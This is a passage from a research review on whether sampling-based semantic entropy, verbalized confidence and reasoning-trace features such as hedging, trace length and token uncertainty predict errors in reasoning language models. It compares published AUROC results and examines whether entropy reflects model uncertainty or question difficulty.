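In the study by Del and colleagues, the comparison closest to a controlled test ran only gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning effort set to low or high, on maths, physics and psychology questions. With the same number of tokens used at each setting, agreement between answers was a markedly weaker predictor of correctness at high effort, while verbalized confidence remained a strong one. The study shows these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

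Comparing short and long traces from the same model removes differences in size and training, but two other differences remain. First, the same token budget produces fewer long traces than short ones. If a long trace uses ten times as many tokens as a short one, two long traces are compared with 20 short ones, and agreement becomes a considerably better predictor with more samples. Second, the model probably gets more questions right when it reasons for longer, so the errors in the two settings occur on different questions. The errors that remain after long reasoning could be harder to detect in either setting.

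Althoubi avoids unequal sample counts by drawing eight samples with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode on and eight with it off. The table gives the AUROC of agreement. The other four benchmarks (AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro) are pooled into one set.

| Model | MATH-500, reasoning off | MATH-500, on | Other four, off | Other four, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.805 |
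| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.893 | 0.830 |

In all four comparisons, agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning turned on, which supports the direction of the gpt-oss-20b result. But accuracy still differed between the two modes. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's single-sample accuracy was 84.4% without reasoning and 94.8% with it.

Pooling the benchmarks probably exaggerates the difference in the last two columns. For example, an easy set might have 90 right and 10 wrong answers, all with full agreement, and a hard set 10 right and 90 wrong answers, all with 30% agreement. Within either set, agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled set the AUROC is 0.90, because agreement identifies which set a question came from. Something similar could have happened with reasoning off, when the Qwen3 models got most AIME problems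 wrong but most MMLU-Pro questions right. With reasoning on, they did well on both, so knowing the benchmark was less useful for predicting errors.

The results for single benchmarks are less consistent. Agreement predicted errors better without reasoning on three of the five, but none of those differences could be distinguished from chance. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was nearly the same with reasoning (0.742) as without (0.735).

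Prompting an ordinary model to reason may even make agreement between its answers a better predictor of correctness. Ding had participants run gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. With the prompt, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.55 to 0.58 on AIME. The increase on GPQA was of borderline statistical significance, and the one on AIME could easily be due to chance.

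More reasoning doesn't always increase agreement. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point raised its answer entropy and lowered its accuracy. The effect of reasoning on how well disagreement predicts errors may therefore depend on how long the model reasons, as well as on whether it reasons at all. At equal numbers of samples, the evidence so far points to at most a small loss in predictive power.

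### GPQA Diamond and the problem of guessing

GPQA Diamond gives the most consistent results across studies. With eight samples, Del and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.756 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.759 for Qwen3-30B and 0.747 for the DeepSeek model. Althoubi found 0.742 and 0.773 for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and 0.745 and 0.800 for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo-3-Think, a fully open reasoning model. All seven scores are between 0.74 and 0.80, although the models' accuracy ranged from 55% to about 71%. Althoubi's intervals, which account for the choice of questions, are about ±0.05.

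Multiple choice limits these scores because a model can guess correctly. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is g, then

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

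k/a + ½ · (1 − k) · g/a.

With four options, g is 0.25. Qwen3-8B was right on 63% of its GPQA answers, so k is about 0.51 and the limit is 0.90. Its AUROC was far lower, at 0.742, so guessing explains only part of the shortfall from 1. The limit matters more for a weaker model such as Gemma-3-12B, an ordinary model that was right on 39% of its answers. Its limit is 0.735, and its AUROC of 0.605 looks less bad compared with that than with 1.

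The limit also helps explain why disagreement tends to predict errors better on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999 and two wrong samples are unlikely to match by chance. In Ding's results, agreement correlated with correctness more strongly on AIME than on GPQA in all six combinations of model and prompt.

Althoubi is also one of the few to test answer entropy itself on reasoning models. Answer entropy's AUROC, averaged over the five benchmarks, was between 0.828 and 0.879 for the study's eight models, four of which were reasoning models. The entropy of the model's probabilities at the answer token was a far less dependable predictor, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for a single model. This would be expected if the trace usually determines the answer before the model writes it. Sampling isn't necessarily the best option, though. According to *SELFDOUBT*,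 a score computed from one trace beat semantic entropy in tests of seven models on benchmarks that included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

### Larger models and near-perfect scores

The highest published figures, which need careful reading, come from *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed answer entropy from five samples for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the full DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC was 1.00 for all five models on AMC, and at least 0.97 wherever they report it on AIME 2024.

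These scores are so high because the study counts a question as reliable only if all five samples are right. Any disagreement then proves that the question is unreliable, since at least one sample must be wrong. If four samples give 12, which is correct, and one gives 18, the entropy is 0.50 and the question counts as a detected failure, even though a majority vote would have returned the right answer.

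Under this definition every reliable question has zero entropy, so the AUROC depends only on w, the share of unreliable questions on which all five samples give the same wrong answer:

AUROC = 1 − w/2.

A score of 1.00 therefore means only that the model never gave five identical wrong answers. The formula also makes the MATH-500 results more informative.

| Model | AUROC on MATH-500 | Unreliable questions with five identical wrong answers |
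|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.817 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.816 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.759 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.694 | 61% |

These shares are surprisingly high. Given Althoubi's AUROC for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500 with reasoning on, at most 12% of the model's wrong answers can be unanimous. Grading probably explains some of the difference, since many MATH-500 answers are formulas and software often marks correct formulas as wrong.

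It is also unclear how much some of these models reasoned. Chaudhury and colleagues give no AUROC for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, presumably because it never got all five samples right on any problem. In Althoubi's experiment, the same model with reasoning turned on got at least half of its samples right on 86% of AIME problems. Chaudhury and colleagues may therefore have tested Qwen3-32B without its long reasoning traces.

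Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used the more usual definition, grading the majority answer from five samples. Their AUROCs for answer entropy were 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. These scores pool 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 formatting tasks, such as listing three colours in a set format. The AUROC was 0.96 on the formatting tasks but only 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.66 on multiple choice. The GSM8K figure is almost identical to the 0.682 that Del and colleagues found with five samples from quite different models.

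The test was small, so the result for GPT-4o is imprecise. GPT-4o was right on 96% of the GSM8K problems and all of the formatting tasks, so nearly all of its errors came from the multiple-choice questions. The 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.51 to 0.77, so the signal could be anywhere from almost useless to fairly good. This problem gets worse with more capable models on existing benchmarks, because they make fewer errors with which to test the signal.

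### Right answers that do not last

When only the majority answer is graded, a low AUROC can understate how useful entropy is to a user who will see only one response. If a model gives the right answer in six of ten samples and the same wrong answer in the other four, the majority answer is right, so the high entropy of 0.67 counts as a false alarm. But the warning is justified for a user who asks the question once, because they have a 40% chance of getting the wrong answer.

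Even strong models answer many questions correctly most of the time but not always. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary text and image questions, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but the average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when a group counted as solved only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

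Some of that fall would occur even if failures were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also made inconsistency more likely by starting from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures are weak evidence about written maths problems. The results are also changing quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months.

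*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that rewording a question changes whether a model answers correctly more often than sampling the same wording again. Four models answered questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than from the same one. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a small Llama model on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, leaving little room for correctness to vary.

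A model can thus look certain of its answer to one wording of a question and answer differently when the question is reworded. The study did not test whether spreading the samples over several wordings would improve the AUROC.

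## Do stated confidence or a single reasoning trace do the job at lower cost?

Measuring disagreement takes several responses, and a reasoning model writes a full trace for each one. If a model averages 8,000 tokens per response, ten samples take 80,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, ten samples for each of 1,000 questions cost $800, compared with $80 for one sample each. Ten direct answers without traces, at about 20 tokens each, would cost far less than a single trace.

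Stopping each trace once its answer is settled, as Scalena and colleagues did, could cut the ten samples to about 36,000 tokens at best. The samples can also run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one. Anyone who already takes a majority vote to improve accuracy can compute the answer entropy from the same samples. But a user who wants only one response would use far fewer tokens by asking for a confidence number, which adds about ten, or by using the trace's length and wording, which adds none.

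### A number from one trace

Del and colleagues measured how well verbalized confidence works with a single response. The table compares it with agreement between samples. The token counts are based on an assumed 8,000 tokens per trace.

| Signal | Traces | Tokens | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 8,000 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 16,000 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
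| Agreement | 5 | 40,000 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 64,000 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

In science and the humanities, the confidence stated in a single response had about the same AUROC as agreement between five samples. On MMLU-Pro maths, its AUROC was 0.787, slightly higher than for agreement between eight. AIME and law were again the exceptions, at only 0.664 and 0.574, lower than for agreement between two samples. These comparisons aren't perfectly fair, because stated confidence was tested on whether a single response was correct, and agreement on whether the majority answer was.

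### Is it the method or the compute?

Podolak and Verma treat sampling and long reasoning as two ways of exploring the same answers, and conclude that the amount of compute matters more than the method. They tested a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. For semantic entropy, the model answered each question ten times without reasoning. For verbalized confidence, they forced it to reason before stating its answer and confidence. The table shows the AUROCs when each method used about 220 tokens per question.

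| Questions | Semantic entropy, ten direct answers | Verbalized confidence, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy did better in every comparison, although the gap on fact retrieval is small enough that it could be due to chance. But reasoning made the model far more accurate, and forcing it to reason for longer made its verbalized confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

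Podolak and Verma also had a separate model estimate the confidence from the chain of thought alone, and found that its estimates were very similar to the first model's. They suggest that verbalized confidence may be just a summary of the alternatives considered in the trace. If so, the first model isn't using private knowledge about itself, and another model could estimate the confidence just as well. The result doesn't prove this, though, because a capable model could also judge from the trace how hard the question is or notice a mistake in the working.

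The claim that compute matters more than the method is harder to accept. At equal compute, the two methods differed by 0.16 over all 270 questions, which is too large a difference to be chance in a sample of that size. Semantic entropy also scored direct answers, while verbalized confidence scored reasoned ones, and reasoning may remove the errors that are easiest to detect.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right directly and 80 right when it reasons, so reasoning fixes 40 of its 60 errors. If entropy has an AUROC of 0.95 on those 40 errors and 0.74 on the other 20, its overall AUROC is

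(40 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.74) / 60 = 0.88.

That matches the published score, but in this example entropy is hardly better than verbalized confidence at finding the errors that remain after reasoning. The user would also be choosing between 40 right answers and 80, a difference that AUROC does not measure.

Podolak and Verma's results support the claim that a model's verbalized confidence is more useful after it has reasoned. However, the two never measured semantic entropy over answers the model gave after reasoning, so their results don't show whether answer entropy is worth the computation it requires.

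*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that reasoning can replace sampling. It tested whether models can describe the spread of their own possible answers and found that they can't, even when they reason first or have been trained to do it. They could do it when the prompt included several of their own sampled outputs. Describing the spread is harder than giving one number, since a model could rank its answers well by confidence without being able to list the alternatives. But the result suggests that one trace leaves out much of what several samples would show.

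### Counting doubts and checks

The wording of a trace may also contain a signal. *SELFDOUBT* counts phrases that express doubt, such as "maybe" or "perhaps", and phrases that indicate checking, such as "verify". Its hedge-to-verify ratio is

h / (v + 1),

where h is the number of hedges and v the number of checks. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check its work.

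Models differ in how they express doubt, so the method builds a separate list of phrases for each one. It starts with words proposed by several language models, then searches 90 of the target model's traces for phrases with similar embeddings. Building the list doesn't require knowing which answers were right. The full SelfDoubt score reverses the ratio's sign, puts the ratio and verbalized confidence on a common scale, and adds them.

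The test covered seven models: two Qwen3 models, two gpt-oss models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each answered questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult logic and language tasks. Trace length was one of the rival methods. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that it is about as informative as verbalized confidence and complementary to it. The table gives average AUROCs over the 21 combinations of model and question set.

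| Method | Traces | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt score | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length and verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.751 |
| Verbalized confidence alone | 1 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.696 |

The SelfDoubt score beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations, using a tenth of the compute. Its lead over a combined measure of trace length and stated confidence could be due to chance, so that measure may provide most of the benefit without counting phrases.

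The semantic entropy baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. *SELFDOUBT* used ten samples and grouped them with an entailment model, but gives little other detail. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so comparing answer letters would have been safer. Semantic entropy scored 0.646 for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, while Del and colleagues used agreement between eight samples and found 0.756 for the same model and questions. Differences in reasoning effort or in which answer was graded could explain part of the gap.

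Across all seven models, semantic entropy averaged 0.72 on GPQA Diamond and the SelfDoubt score averaged 0.77. In the studies by Althoubi and by Del and colleagues, agreement between eight samples scored 0.74 to 0.80 on the same questions. The SelfDoubt score is therefore probably about as good as eight-sample agreement on GPQA, but not clearly better. Matching that performance with one trace instead of eight would still take much less compute.

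The two methods tied at 0.899 on a second measure, the average accuracy of the answers a user would keep at every possible cut-off. Much of the tie comes from one run, Gemini on BBH, where semantic entropy scored 0.904 and SelfDoubt 0.709, although their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.663 and 0.640). That gap is hard to explain if both methods were scoring the same answers.

### Traces with no hedging

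In *SELFDOUBT*, 25% of traces contained no hedges, and 96% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. One person examined the 54 unhedged answers that were marked wrong, judged only eight to be mistakes by the model, and attributed the rest to grading errors or ambiguous questions. The check didn't include hedged traces, so it doesn't show how many of their apparent errors were also due to grading.

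How often this helps depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges on 53% of questions and was right on 98% of those. Qwen3-4B avoided hedges on only 4% of questions. Gemini produced only seven traces without hedges, and four of them had correct answers. Claude, Grok and Gemini show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full trace, so a change to the summaries could change the hedge count even if the model stayed the same.

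The eight genuine mistakes had an average verbalized confidence of 98%, so adding verbalized confidence as a second signal would not have caught them either.

### Following the uncertainty along a trace

Someone with access to a model's internals can use the probabilities behind the text instead of its wording. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty at every token of a single trace in three ways:

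- the entropy of the next-token distribution;
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5;
- how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the model's weights, as an estimate of how well the training data support it.

They then repeated all three measurements with the model's eventual answer in place of the next token. For each of the six resulting curves, they recorded its average level in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer was right.

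| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The AUROCs are good for a single trace on GSM8K but close to chance for two models on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, an existing measure that averages confidence over the trace did equally well (0.728).

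Wrong traces generally had higher token-level uncertainty than right ones, and it usually fell less as the trace went on. Other patterns varied with the type of model. In Llama 3.1, the uncertainty curves were straighter for right answers, but in the two reasoning models they were straighter for wrong answers. A classifier trained on one model may therefore fail on another, and each new model would need its own set of graded answers.

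The full method also takes more compute than generating one trace. Measuring sensitivity to the weights requires an extra backward pass through the model for every token, and the curves for the eventual answer require another forward and backward pass. However, classifiers that used only one of the simpler measures reached AUROCs of up to 0.78, and the next-token versions of these measures add almost no compute to generation.

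Grünefeld and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens of a trace. If this held for long traces, a user could abandon a bad attempt early and avoid generating most of it. But a solution to a grade-school problem may be only a few hundred tokens long, so for some of these models 300 tokens could be most of the trace. They also didn't compare their method with disagreement between samples, and the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

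### Confidently wrong

The main danger of relying on verbalized confidence is that reasoning models often state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets and found that the models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the worst.

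More reasoning had mixed effects. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced calibration error by 5.5. But Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning also made the models more confident in some wrong answers. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Calibration error rose by the same amounts, because accuracy on these questions was zero.

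An overconfident model can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones, but a user who accepts everything above 85% would accept many wrong answers. Stated confidence also covers a narrow range in practice. If a model states its confidence in steps of five and rarely goes below 85%, most answers get one of four values, and many right and wrong answers get the same one.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It traced the parts of a model that produce the confidence number and found that they respond to which answer the model has chosen, but hardly to whether it is correct. A plausible wrong answer had about the same effect as the right one. If reasoning models work similarly, a trace that leads firmly to a wrong answer would also produce a high confidence number.

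One remedy is to have a fresh copy of the model criticise the trace. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a model gave 75% confidence to the answer that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961 (the correct year was 1969). A second pass flagged the trace's reliance on biographical guesswork and lowered the confidence to 20%. Such criticism improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident. The four models tested date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the remedy needs retesting on current ones.

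### Wording depends on training

Hedges such as "perhaps" are useful only if the model writes them more often when it is likely to be wrong. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it averaged 0.68 and was right 6% of the time. Its average tone therefore didn't show which set of questions it was better at, although tone could still help to rank answers within one set.

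Gani and colleagues mainly compared how decisive the text sounded with estimates of the model's internal confidence. Training a model to reason did not by itself bring the two closer together. Training on another model's traces could change the internal confidence without a matching change in the wording. The estimates of internal confidence also disagreed on the same traces, so there was no single correct value for the wording to match.

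Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make a model do this, either during its reasoning or at the end. This might produce a better signal than the hedges a model happens to write. But if training can shape the signal, training for a different purpose, such as shorter or more assertive traces, could also remove it.

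In *SELFDOUBT*, on average, about 25% of traces had no hedges and were right 96% of the time, while the rest were right about 75% of the time. Suppose further training removed the hedges from a random half of the remaining traces without changing any answers. The share of traces with no hedges would rise to about 63%, but their accuracy would fall to 83%. A user who automatically accepted answers from traces with no hedges would then accept more answers, with no warning that they had become less reliable. *SELFDOUBT* acknowledges that it didn't test this kind of change.

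Agreement between answers is also affected by training, as the results on RLVR show, but a change in style alone wouldn't alter it.

### When more samples are worth the money

Another sample is most useful when the uncertainty shows up as differences between traces. In the ambiguous word problem, a trace that takes the first reading may reach 12 without considering the second. Its wording and verbalized confidence would both suggest that 12 is correct. A second sample has a 50% chance of giving 18 and revealing the ambiguity. This is probably why Del and colleagues got such good results from combining verbalized confidence with two samples, which take a fifth of the compute of ten.

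A user can also draw extra samples only for doubtful questions. *SELFDOUBT* describes a rule that accepts unhedged traces immediately, then accepts others if their score is high enough. It accepted 71% of answers, and 90% of those were right. Drawing nine more samples for only the remaining 29% would take an average of 1 + 0.29 × 9 ≈ 3.6 traces per question instead of ten.

The drawback is that the rule accepts some wrong answers without further checking. Out of 100 questions, the models got about 20 wrong, and the rule accepted about seven of those. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a medical or legal question, preventing a mistake may justify the compute needed for even a second full trace.

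For mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, a response from a different model is a better use of the same money.

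## Do these results show that semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty?

Not by themselves. They show that the entropy of a model's final answers often predicts errors, but a number can do that without measuring uncertainty. There are at least three ways to interpret it:

- The state reading: the model has an internal state of being more or less sure of the answer, and the spread of its answers reveals that state.
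- The spread reading: entropy describes how much the outputs vary under particular sampling settings, and nothing more.
- The difficulty reading: hard questions scatter any model's answers, so entropy mostly measures a property of the question.

Keeling and Street (2024) give the clearest version of the state reading in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They ask whether models have credences, which are degrees of belief that help to explain behaviour. A model could have credences without being conscious, as long as some internal state played the role that confidence plays in people. If someone asks a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, gets "David Fincher" 95 times and infers that the model is 95% confident, they are making a literal claim about such a state. Keeling and Street think these states plausibly exist, but find the evidence inconclusive.

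Keeling and Street also give the best argument for reading semantic entropy as a measure of the spread of a model's answers. The user chooses the sampling settings that affect the spread, whereas a credence would presumably be encoded in the model's weights. They know of no mechanism that would make the spread reliably reflect credences, even with suitable settings.

There is direct evidence that semantic entropy reflects a question's difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a question's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of 500 maths problems, semantic entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with difficulty, so how much one model's answers differ from each other helps predict how other models will do.

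### Why error prediction can't decide

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, but this is not evidence against the view that it measures the model's uncertainty. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia is certain and wrong, and a perfect measure of that person's uncertainty would be zero. Cho and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe semantic entropy's limitation as measuring uncertainty rather than correctness.

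Predicting errors well doesn't establish the state reading either, because a score can do this just by separating easy questions from hard ones, as the example of pooled benchmarks showed. Such a score can even be perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is right on 95% of attempts at easy questions and 5% of attempts at hard ones, with every answer scored 0.95 or 0.05 to match. With equal numbers of each type, the AUROC is 0.95, but the score doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

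The spread reading also predicts that errors will be more common when sampled answers disagree. If a question has one right answer and two sampled answers differ in meaning, at least one of them is wrong, whatever is happening inside the model.

### What would tell the readings apart?

The readings make different predictions about what happens when something other than the question changes.

| What changes | State reading | Spread reading | Difficulty reading |
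|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | One setting gives the true value and others distort it | No setting is more correct than another | Questions keep roughly the same order |
| Training | Abstentions and stated confidence change along with entropy | Entropy can change alone | Questions keep roughly the same order |
| Length of reasoning | Entropy falls as the model becomes more willing to commit | Entropy can go either way | Questions keep roughly the same order |
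| Evidence against the answer | Entropy rises | Entropy can go either way | Entropy changes only if the question gets easier or harder |
| Irrelevant text in the prompt | Entropy stays the same | Entropy can go either way | Entropy stays the same |

On the spread reading, semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary and nothing more. Only the "nothing more" can be tested, because almost any result is compatible with the rest. It would be wrong if entropy predicted what the model does in a different setting, such as which questions it declines to answer. The test would have to compare questions that the model gets right equally often and that are equally hard for other models.

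Temperature is a problem for the view that semantic entropy reveals a state of the model, because changing it can change which questions have higher entropy, as well as the entropy values themselves. Suppose a model splits its one-token answers to question A 60–40. On question B, it gives one answer 80% of the time and each of 20 others 1% of the time. At temperature 1, B has the higher entropy (1.10 against 0.67). At temperature 0.5, B's entropy drops to 0.03 and A's only to 0.62. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to say which temperature reveals the state. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, since this uses the probabilities that the model learned in training, but several of the main studies of reasoning models sampled at 0.6.

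That suggestion makes most sense for a model trained only to predict text. Suppose a model's internal state amounts to 60% confidence in 12 and 40% in 18. Next-token training penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to what actually comes next. The average penalty is lowest if the model answers 12 with probability 0.6, so the entropy of 0.67 matches the state. RLVR rewards only correct answers. If the model answers 12 with probability x, its expected reward is

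0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when x is 1. Training can therefore push the entropy towards zero while the doubt stays exactly as it was. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this, but then the entropy depends partly on the size of the penalty.

If this happened, entropy would fall while the model kept abstaining as often and stating the same confidence. That would be strong evidence against the state reading for models trained with RLVR. The Llama model's answers to AIME 2025 became much less scattered with almost no gain in accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation, but also with the model becoming more confident without good reason. Telling the two apart requires measuring abstentions and stated confidence before and after training.

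Reasoning length is a less useful test. If entropy predicts errors less well after long reasoning, the remaining errors may just be the confident ones, which is consistent with the state reading. The evidence for such a drop is also fragile. Althoubi found one when turning reasoning on and off in the same model, but in a comparison of different models, agreement worked very slightly better in the reasoning models.

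### Holding difficulty fixed

When Bao and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly, entropy still had an average correlation of 0.44 with difficulty. This controls for whether the graded answer was right, but not for how reliably the model gets the question right. A model might succeed on 99% of attempts at one question and 60% at another, yet get both right when graded. The state reading also predicts higher entropy on the less reliable question, so the result doesn't favour the difficulty reading.

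The more informative test instead holds difficulty fixed and checks whether the score still predicts errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, ran this test on verbalized confidence in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks. They grouped questions by how many of the other three models had solved them, then computed the AUROC within each group. The average AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so verbalized confidence isn't just an estimate of difficulty.

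They didn't apply this control to semantic entropy, and their maths results suggest that it might do worse. Semantic entropy had its highest AUROCs (0.86 to 0.91) on OlympiadBench, a set of maths problems where holding difficulty fixed also lowered the AUROC of verbalized confidence the most, by about 0.10. Some of semantic entropy's success in maths could likewise come from separating easy problems from hard ones. If its AUROC fell to 0.5 under this control, the difficulty reading would be the best of the three. The control is coarse, though, because three other models give only four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ in difficulty.

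Token-level certainty, which averages how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, looks more like a measure of difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of it in five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. For every model and version, it was better at identifying questions the model usually gets right than at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, it distinguished right from wrong responses at close to chance level.

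However, Zhou and colleagues measured how hard each question was for the model itself, and that kind of difficulty isn't really an alternative to uncertainty. If one model has trouble with a question that is easy for others, an entropy that reflects this trouble measures something about that model. Difficulty is a separate explanation only when it is measured using other models or people.

### Adding evidence to the prompt

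A person's uncertainty should change with relevant evidence but not with irrelevant text. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested whether uncertainty measures behave this way when the prompt includes a document. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on short factual questions. The table shows average semantic entropy on PopQA, one of the question sets. The values can exceed ln 10 because this version of semantic entropy uses the probabilities of the texts.

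| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 |
| Irrelevant | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Contains the answer | 3.19 | 3.26 |

The drop in entropy with a relevant document fits all three readings, but the drop with an irrelevant one counts against the state and difficulty readings, since irrelevant text gives no reason for confidence and doesn't make the question easier. When Llama 2 kept the same answer despite the irrelevant document, entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32, so the overall drop must come from questions where the document changed the answer. Perhaps the model often replied that the document didn't help, which would make its samples agree without making it surer of the fact.

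Giving the model evidence against its answer is a stricter test. Llama 2 sometimes gave the same wrong answer with and without a document that contained the right one. If entropy measures uncertainty, the document should have raised it in those cases, but it went from 4.39 to 4.11, a drop that could be due to chance. With documents from an ordinary search method, which don't always contain the right answer, entropy fell significantly, from 4.16 to 3.55.

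These results are evidence against the view that semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty, but they come from two old models that answered in a few words. A reasoning model can compare a document with what it learned in training before it answers, so its final answers might respond more sensibly to the document.

### Comparing entropy with other measures

Psychologists assess whether a test measures what it is supposed to (its construct validity) partly by comparing it with other measures of the same thing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares measures of confidence in this way for Qwen2.5-14B on classification tasks. Confidence based on token probabilities correlated positively with stated confidence in 15 of 16 settings, but low entropy over the answer options often went with low stated confidence.

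The negative correlations are weaker evidence against entropy than they seem, because the stated confidence in the entropy comparison was an average over all the options. A model that is sure of one option out of four might rate them 100, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 25, while an unsure model might rate each one 50. The averaging alone could therefore make the correlations negative.

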